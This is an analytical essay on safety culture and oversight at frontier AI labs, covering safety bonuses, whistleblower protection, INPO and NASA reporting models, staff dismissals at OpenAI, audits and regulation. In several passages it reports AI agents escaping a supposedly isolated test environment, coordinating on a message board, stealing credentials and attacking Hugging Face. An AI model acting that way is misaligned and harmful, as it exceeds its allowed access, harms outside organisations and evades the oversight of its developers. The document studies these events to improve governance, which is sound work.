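A serious objection is that safety bonuses can make people hide accidents. Staff who earn more when there are fewer incidents can either prevent incidents or report fewer of them, and reporting fewer is easier. Hopkins and Maslen describe companies that found clever ways to classify injuries so that they did not count. Because of this problem, some authorities think employers should never pay bonuses for low injury rates.

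The objection is valid for rewards based on low incident counts. These would do more harm at a frontier lab than at a refinery, because an injured worker is hard to overlook, while an agent's escape may appear only in a few log lines that nobody has to read. Paying staff for low escape counts would discourage them from looking for escapes. Rewarding actions is safer, although people can game those rewards too.

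| Reward for | What it encourages | How staff could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few incidents | Prevention, or silence | Hide or reclassify incidents | Do not use it |
| Detection | Early reports and searches of old logs | Report trivia, or leave flaws in place to find later | Pay by seriousness, and not for one's own planted flaws |
| Closed actions | Timely repairs | Close the easy items, or mark unfinished work as done | Rank items by risk and have outsiders inspect a sample |
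| Justified delay | Stopping when the evidence is worrying | Delay needlessly | Have people outside the release team judge the evidence available at the time |

Rewarding detection makes sense because labs often learn of breaches late. OpenAI and Anthropic both found old break-ins by searching past runs, and a lab that wants more such searches should promote the people who do them. It should reward whoever raises a problem, even if that person helped cause it through an honest mistake.

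BP's experience shows the limits of counting closed safety actions. In 2003, managers at Texas City set a goal for closing safety actions, but they didn't add one specifically for process safety until early 2005, shortly before the explosion. A lab could make the same mistake if it counted completed training courses while leaving a gap in its test environment open for months.

Justified delay is the hardest of these to reward, and probably the most valuable. If the on-call staff had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, they would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody would have known, and the visible result would have been late test scores. A lab that waited for proof that a stop was necessary would almost never reward one. To reward justified delay, a lab would have to judge whether a competent person with the same evidence would have stopped, and give the same reward whether the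 alarm turned out to be real or false.

Someone also has to decide who deserves the reward. If the manager whose release was late decides, the first person to claim it may be refused, and other staff will learn from that not to try. A head of safety whose own pay does not depend on the release would be a better choice. The lab could also record the reward in the employee's promotion file, where it would count for longer than a single bonus.

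## The case for protecting people who report problems

Rewarding people for stopping work does little good if nobody tells them there is a reason to stop. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the agents' message board. People who would reform reporting first see this as the central failure. They think the most important change is to make sure bad news reaches someone who can act on it, such as a head of safety who can halt a run.

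Fear is one reason that bad news isn't passed on, but there are more ordinary ones. The team that saw the board in May may not have known whom to tell, and there is no public evidence that anyone on it was afraid. News can also reach the right department and go no further. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

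### Why better-led hospital units had more recorded errors

Much of the research on fear of speaking up comes from Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. In the 1990s she joined a study of drug errors in hospitals, in which investigators spent six months identifying errors in eight units by reading patients' charts and asking staff. Edmondson surveyed the staff about teamwork and leadership, and expected the better-led units to make fewer mistakes. Recorded error rates varied about tenfold across the units, and the better-led units tended to have higher rates.

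Edmondson suspected that staff in those units were simply more willing to talk about errors. She had a research assistant, who knew neither the error rates nor her hunch, observe the units and interview staff. The assistant's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. However, eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made.

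She called the quality she was looking for psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes and raise doubts without being punished. In a 1999 study she measured it in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, where 427 people responded to statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Managers and others who used each team's work rated its performance. Teams that felt safer asked for more feedback and discussed their errors more, and teams that did these things got better ratings. The study looked at one company at a single point in time, so it's possible that success made the teams feel safe.

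Rank also affects how safe people feel speaking up. In 2006, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson published a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller in units where the doctors in charge invited other people's views. A lab's equivalent of the respiratory therapist might be a contractor who reads agents' logs and notices something odd before any researcher does.

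A lab whose managers hear of few problems may therefore have few problems, or it may have staff who keep quiet.

Making people feel safe to report problems is not enough, because a warning can reach executives and still not prevent a failure. Roger Boisjoly's warning about the shuttle's O-rings reached a vice president. If the New York Times is right, OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. Kroll and colleagues argue that dissent also needs standing and a real capacity to affect decisions. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect because the rest of the group could tell that the dissent was not authentic. They think it helps if an organisation agrees beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, so that people do not have to win the argument again each time. This proposal therefore includes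 a duty to answer reports as well as protection for the people who make them.

### What a just culture forgives

No organisation can promise that people who report a problem will never face discipline, because some of them will have caused it deliberately. In a just culture, the organisation punishes recklessness but not honest error or reporting. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wrote a guide to the idea for health care executives in 2001, and his later work distinguishes three kinds of conduct.

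| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An engineer mistypes a network rule and leaves a test environment open to the internet | Console the engineer, and make the mistake harder to repeat |
| At-risk behaviour | An engineer skips the network check because everyone does and nothing has ever gone wrong | Coach the engineer, and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive |
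| Recklessness | An engineer knows that agents are reaching the internet and turns off the alarm to finish the run | Discipline the engineer |

The response should depend on what the person knew and chose, regardless of the outcome. An engineer who mistypes a network rule should get the same treatment whether AI agents use the error to attack a hospital or never notice it. This is hard to stick to when the lab is under legal pressure from the hospital.

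At-risk behaviour is where the normalisation of deviance happens. If managers punish one engineer for a shortcut that the whole team takes, the rest of the team will probably keep taking it and stop mentioning it.

The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, which asks colleagues with similar training whether they would have done the same thing in the same position. If they might well have, punishing the individual makes little sense. OpenAI could apply this test to the alert of 27 June by showing the evidence to responders who do not know the outcome and asking whether they would have stopped ExploitGym.

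The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that somebody has to decide where a shortcut becomes recklessness, and that person may have a stake in the decision. A manager who pressed for the test to start on time, for example, has a reason to call the engineer reckless. Marx's categories are still useful, but a lab that adopts them can't let managers decide cases in which their own choices are in question.

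### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

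The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the job of receiving reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way ever since:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew sends NASA a report, with a name and contact details.
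2. At least two analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read it within about three working days to see whether anyone needs an urgent warning. They may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and strips identifying details from what it keeps.
4. If the analysts see a hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else could fix it, such as an airport or manufacturer. They cannot order anyone to act.
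5. NASA adds reports to a public database and publishes lessons from them in a monthly bulletin called *Callback*.

The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it. If it learns in some other way of a violation they reported, it can still put the violation on their record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person filed the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

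Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also excludes cases that show a lack of competence or qualification. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule can still lose their licence, even if they report it.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all. NASA's staff read every report but can fully analyse only some. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals do not show how common a problem is, and it would be hard to work out how many crashes the system has prevented. But pilots keep using it, which suggests they trust NASA to protect them.

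### An equivalent for AI labs

Copying NASA's reporting programme directly would not work at an AI lab, because AI engineers have no licence to lose. They have to fear punishment from their employer, so the employer has to give the immunity. Airlines' own safety action programmes, which run alongside NASA's, are a closer model. A committee reviews each report, with one member from the airline, one from the FAA and usually one from the employees' union. If all of them accept the report into the programme, the airline and the FAA agree to correct the problem without punishing the person who reported it.

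Inside a lab, reports could go to a small office that does not answer to the research leadership and has access to the logs. Its review committee would need a member from outside management to fill the union's role. The office would also need to accept reports from contractors, since the misunderstanding was between two companies, Anthropic and Irregular.

AI labs have no shared body like NASA that has the expertise to understand a report and no power to punish anyone over it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But the labs fund it, and an employee may doubt that it would protect them from its own members. A regulator would have the same problem as the FAA, because it could punish the people whose reports it needs. A university or nonprofit with public funding might do better.

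Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are thousands of flight crews but only a handful of frontier labs. Anyone in the field who read about a message board in ExploitGym would know which lab the report came from. The receiving body would therefore have to reduce each report to its lesson. Here, that might be to check whether a supposedly isolated test environment can reach the internet, a warning that could have helped Anthropic and Meta in the spring. The body would also have to withhold details of any flaw until someone had fixed it. Like NASA, it would need to make an exception to anonymity for serious harm, so that if agents broke into another organisation, the victim would be told, with names included, as it should be.

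### The October dismissals

At the start of October, around the time David Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Its statement to NPR was slightly different, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment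 to safety* (NPR, 2026). OpenAI said the three had violated policies more than once and, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. That could mean the work with the group was part of the complaint.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking details of a model design that is harder to monitor to The Information, and say the resulting article undermined their work. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

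Each gives a different account of the reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

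Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), it said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to go ahead with embedding outside safety auditors, keep frontier models monitorable,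 and support open dialogue between its researchers and outside ones. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Neither account gives enough detail to settle the matter. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, who received it, or which rule each had broken. It may have good reasons, because employers seldom publish allegations against named people and the details might be sensitive. The former employees can only answer the accusations they have heard, and OpenAI says there is more. METR declined to comment.

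The two sides also disagree about the company's policies. OpenAI says they were clear, but the letter describes policies that the company was still developing during the investigation, and asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations. A dated copy of the policies would help settle this, but neither side had published one by 9 October.

### What colleagues can see

The three former employees say OpenAI's dismissals have made their colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if the dismissals were justified.

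An engineer elsewhere in the company who knows only what has been in the news can't tell whether the three seriously misused secrets or the company invented a pretext. The engineer just sees colleagues who worked on safety leave within a day, with no specific reason given. The sensible response is to be more careful about talking to outsiders, and perhaps about being noticed at all.

A small change in perceived risk can matter a lot. Suppose the engineer would lose $1.5 million in shares on dismissal. If they think the chance that raising a concern would cost them their job is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of raising it is $1,500. If the dismissals lead them to think it is 1 in 50, the expected cost is $30,000. (These figures are invented, apart from the $1.5 million, which is about OpenAI's average stock pay per employee.)

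Visible due process would help staff tell the two situations apart. If they know that the accused received the charge in writing and had a chance to answer it, and that someone independent of management examined the evidence, a justified dismissal looks justified even when the evidence stays secret. OpenAI says it investigated thoroughly, but it has not said whether anyone outside management reviewed the investigation. A company that is in the right gains most from such a review, because without one it faces suspicion from staff that it doesn't deserve.

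### From silence agreements to legal protection

Staff at OpenAI had an earlier reason for suspicion. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

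Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking labs to allow criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body.

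A dispute from the same spring resembles the one in October 2026. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback, and that his earlier memo to the board about weak security had angered managers. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal, and outsiders never learned enough to judge that case either.

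California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report problems. It protects those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and report concerns to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

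The act leaves considerable gaps. It defines catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An on-call responder worried about an alert would not know whether it qualified. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR or the press. It would therefore give little direct protection to someone whose employer objected to what they told an outside evaluator.

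European rules are broader in some respects. The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It covers contractors and former staff, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Its protection for an employee in San Francisco is less certain.

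Companies can promise more than the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90% for their commitments on speaking up. The version of Anthropic's policy assessed in the paper lets people report anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report is about that officer. Anthropic was also the only one of the 12 to rule out non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

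OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't commit the company to not retaliating. OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns does forbid retaliation, so the score understates its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that they measured what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do.

### When a secret is also a warning

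Labs have serious reasons to keep secrets. A description of how agents escaped can help an attacker until someone fixes the vulnerability. Training methods are very valuable to rivals and foreign governments, and test logs may contain other people's data. An employee who shares something in good faith may misjudge what a reader could do with it. If labs could not enforce confidentiality, they would probably give safety staff and outside evaluators less access, which would be bad for safety.

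But the company decides what counts as confidential, and it has a stake in that decision. Evidence that a model is hard to monitor is commercially sensitive because it is alarming. Outside investigators also need more than polished documents. Korbak and colleagues report that close communication was essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation, and argue that safety depends on such "high-bandwidth" work.

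Much of this conflict goes away if the rules depend on who receives the information. Safety staff could tell the board's safety committee anything, and give a regulator anything relevant to a danger. Evaluators under contract could see logs, incident records and unreleased test results, but not model weights or unrelated trade secrets. The public could learn that a danger exists and how serious it is, without the details an attacker would need. Staff would also need someone who could give a written ruling on a doubtful case the same day, and the ruling would protect anyone who followed it.

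Hard cases would remain, such as a company refusing to let an employee tell evaluators about a danger the employee thinks is urgent. The employee could then go to a regulator, but the regulator may be slow or may not understand the problem. The EU's exception for imminent danger is a reasonable last resort, although anyone who uses it risks a court disagreeing about how imminent the danger was.

### A procedure for a concern

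If OpenAI had used the following procedure in May, the team that noticed the message board would have been due a written answer by about 9 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

1. **Receipt.** Anyone who works for the lab, including contractors, can report a concern to an officer outside the research leadership, with or without giving a name. The officer acknowledges it within one working day and says who is responsible for it. If harm could be imminent, the officer immediately tells whoever has stop authority.
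2. **Deadline.** The answer is due within ten working days. The officer records the date in a register that the board's safety committee can read, and any missed deadline goes to the committee.
3. **Independent review.** The reviewer had no part in the decision at issue and does not answer for the release. They can read the relevant logs and question the people involved. If the concern is about the chief executive or the head of safety, the committee appoints a reviewer from outside the company.
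4. **Written answer.** The reviewer tells the reporter what they found and what the lab will do by what date, or why it will do nothing. Anonymous reporters can read the answer by using a reference number.
5. **Appeal to the board.** The reporter has ten working days to appeal to the safety committee, which replies in writing within another ten. Reporters may go to a regulator at any stage without waiting for the committee.
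6. **Review of any later dismissal.** For two years after a report, the lab cannot complete the reporter's dismissal until an outside lawyer or retired judge, chosen by the committee, has reviewed it. The same applies to anyone who worked on an incident investigation, since people in Korbak's position may never have filed a formal concern. The lab can cut off the person's access to its systems at once to protect its secrets, but pay and share vesting continue. The employee receives the allegation in writing and can answer it. Within 20 working days, the reviewer decides whether the lab would have dismissed someone who had done the same thing and reported nothing. If so, the dismissal goes ahead, and the lab tells staff which rule the person broke and that the reviewer agreed. If not, the person returns to work.

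## The case for pressure from outside the company

A lab could appoint an independent head of safety, rewrite its bonus rules and protect everyone who reports a problem, then drop all of it a year later because a competitor was about to release a better model. People who put outside pressure first expect something like this to happen, even at a lab whose managers sincerely want to be careful. Those managers may still conclude, perhaps correctly, that their company would lose by being careful alone.

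### Why a careful lab may lose

Suppose two labs each have a model that needs another month of safety checks. Each can finish the checks or skip them. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the labs, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B checks | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each lab would rather they both check than both skip. But if Lab B checks, Lab A gets 4 by skipping and only 3 by checking. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 1 by skipping and nothing by checking. Whatever Lab B does, Lab A does better by skipping. The same is true of Lab B, so both skip and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

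An outsider can change the result by punishing labs that skip the check. In this table, a lab always gains 1 by skipping. If the outsider notices a skipped check with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, a lab that skips expects to lose *qP*, so checking becomes the better choice once *qP* is more than 1. A penalty slightly above 1 is enough if the outsider notices every skipped check, but if it notices only a quarter of them, the penalty must be above 4, which is more than the lab could win by racing.

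The labs might also keep checking without an outsider, because they compete repeatedly. If Lab A skips a check once and Lab B responds by skipping from then on, Lab A gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. But Lab B can respond only if it finds out about a check skipped inside another company. And a lab that thinks the race will soon be decided has less reason to worry about later rounds.

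The labs' behaviour in 2026 fits this model only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without a promise that the other would. A lab that causes an accident can lose customers and staff, so skipping isn't always the better choice, and a two-week pause may do a lab little harm. The model is more convincing for delays of many months. In September the chief executives of both companies called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), which is consistent with preferring mutual caution but not wanting to go first.

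### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

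The chief executives of American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, before the presidential commission on the accident released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. William Lee of Duke Power, who led the effort, later said the utilities had realised that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (Nuclear Energy Institute, 1999). Another meltdown could have turned public opinion against nuclear power and closed everyone's plants. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

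INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes performance standards, written by INPO and the utilities, that often go beyond the legal minimum. Teams that include staff from other utilities evaluate each plant against them. Inspections last five to six weeks and take place every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. INPO had about 360 staff in 2007, and the industry lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.

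Each evaluation ends with a numerical grade and a briefing for the utility's chief executive. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a yearly meeting at which the chief executives see one another's grades. It is harder for a chief executive to ignore having the worst grade in the country in front of peers than to ignore a consultant's report.

The grades also affect insurance. INPO lets the utilities' mutual insurer read its evaluations, and James Ellis, a former president of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons its judgements matter. If a utility doesn't respond, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a member, but a suspended utility would have had trouble getting insured.

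### Whether self-policing needs a regulator

The commentator Jack Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, attributes INPO's effectiveness to shared liability and experienced inspectors, and is mostly critical of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rees also admires INPO but thinks its authority depends on a regulator that can close plants.

What happened at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania supports Rees's argument. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then told the utility's board that senior management was at fault, and the utility's two top executives soon left. INPO knew what was wrong and could say so bluntly, but the company did not act until the NRC's shutdown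 had stopped the plant from making money.

Plants improved a great deal over this period. In the early 1980s, a typical plant generated 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant generated more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

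These are INPO's own figures, and INPO was not the only influence. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, bigger companies bought some of the weaker plants, and changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives the utilities' staff most of the credit. Also, the share of possible output measures production. Jim Riccio of Greenpeace complained that owners were running plants "to the verge of breakdown", according to The Electricity Forum's *25 years after Three Mile Island, concerns linger*.

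A reactor that avoids sudden shutdowns is usually safer and also earns more, so INPO was often asking utilities to do something profitable. A lab that delays a release gives up revenue and may fall behind competitors, so outsiders would probably have to push it harder than INPO pushed utilities.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a quarter-inch layer of metal held back the cooling water, and Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island.

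The damage had developed over years, with visible signs. Rust clogged some air filters so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of every month. A photograph from 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid. Lochbaum blames managers who repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. INPO's teams had visited, and the NRC had inspectors based on site, but none of them recognised how far the plant had declined.

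The NRC had nearly found the hole earlier. Similar reactors had developed cracks in their lids, and in the autumn of 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay, and that the agency had in effect wanted proof of danger before it would close a plant. NASA's managers put the same burden of proof on the Columbia engineers less than a year after the hole was found.

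INPO called the discovery a "defining moment". It got every American plant to act on the lessons and published principles of safety culture in 2004. It now discusses a plant's culture with the chief executive at the end of each evaluation. The outsiders had missed the problem, but they made sure every other plant heard about it, which nobody had done after the stuck valve in 1977.

### Six days at OpenAI

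Frontier labs have no equivalent of INPO's inspectors. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

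The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the break-in. It also excluded whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, although OpenAI had found stolen credentials for four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The researchers depended on OpenAI for evidence. They could ask for data but could not search its systems, and they could not question the model that had run about 95% of the attacking agents. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the researchers gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had run most of the remaining agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back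 twice and gave them more information each time. Greenblatt said their understanding of what had happened changed greatly on the last visit, when they got much more complete data.

OpenAI deserves credit for those invitations. It also let the researchers publish the terms of their work and say whether it had removed anything important. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR also acknowledged that its researchers had worried, while drafting and redacting, about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs a lab's invitation to examine the next accident will have the same worry.

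The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents. It is separate from the regulators, so it can criticise them too.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The company | The board |
| Who sets the questions | The company and the investigators, by agreement | The board |
| Access to evidence | What the company agrees to provide | Power to inspect wreckage and records and to compel testimony |
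| Time | Six days on site | Often a year or more |
| Control of publication | The company can redact non-public information | The board publishes its own findings |
| Power to order changes | None | None, though the Department of Transportation must reply to recommendations made to it |

The board also relies on the companies it investigates. An aircraft manufacturer sends engineers to help, because nobody else understands the aircraft as well, but a board investigator is in charge. Cooperating is less risky for a company because the board doesn't assign legal blame and people suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence.

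An equivalent board for AI could have required the on-call staff of 27 June to explain why they advised against stopping ExploitGym. It could also have asked who received that advice, and examined the May warning that METR's agreement left out. It would be slower than METR, and a year is a long time when labs release new models every few months. It could reduce this problem by publishing the facts early and its analysis later, as the transport board already does with its preliminary reports.

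### What governments can make a lab do

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, including for unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

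The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the timetable reported in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

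OpenAI already has a board safety committee and staff who monitor its models, so the outside auditor is probably the biggest change for it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. A promise to a president may still carry some weight, because these companies sell to the government and need its goodwill.

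Besides protecting whistleblowers, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, but another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on the deception clause.

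The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August, under its AI Act, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. But the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, so the Commission's case could depend on the small share of the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was for sale.

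| Source of pressure | What it asks of a lab | If the lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| White House review order, June 2026 | Early access for national security agencies to models with strong hacking abilities | Nothing; the government cannot block a launch |
| White House Accord | Internal team, outside auditor, minimum controls, board review | Political displeasure |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the lab follows, and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
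| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, reports of serious incidents, and information and access for the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sales |

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the June order. In the payoff table, California's maximum fine is a very small *P* for a company worth $852 billion. Europe's maximum fine is much larger, about $1.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion in revenue, but the European Commission first has to find out about the violation.

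### What an auditor would need to see

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that outsiders can't fully rely on what labs report about their own models' safety (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Labs can't publish everything, because some details would help attackers or competitors. An auditor can see the confidential details and tell everyone else whether the lab's claims are accurate.

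The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would have access to training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff. Some findings would expire when the systems changed, and a serious incident would trigger a new review.

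The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, the auditor has more access to confidential information and examines more of the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level. The White House Accord calls for an auditor but doesn't specify a level, so two companies could both comply with audits of very different depth.

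### How outside pressure can go wrong

Utilities learned from Three Mile Island that "compliance with regulations did not necessarily mean safety", in Lee's words. An auditor could confirm that a lab has a form for checking internet access, and that an engineer signed it each time, without noticing that the check had never delayed a test. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into box-ticking. It would then do harm, because the lab could answer any doubt by pointing to its clean audit. Auditors would have to examine decisions as well as documents, and how well they can measure a culture is a separate problem.

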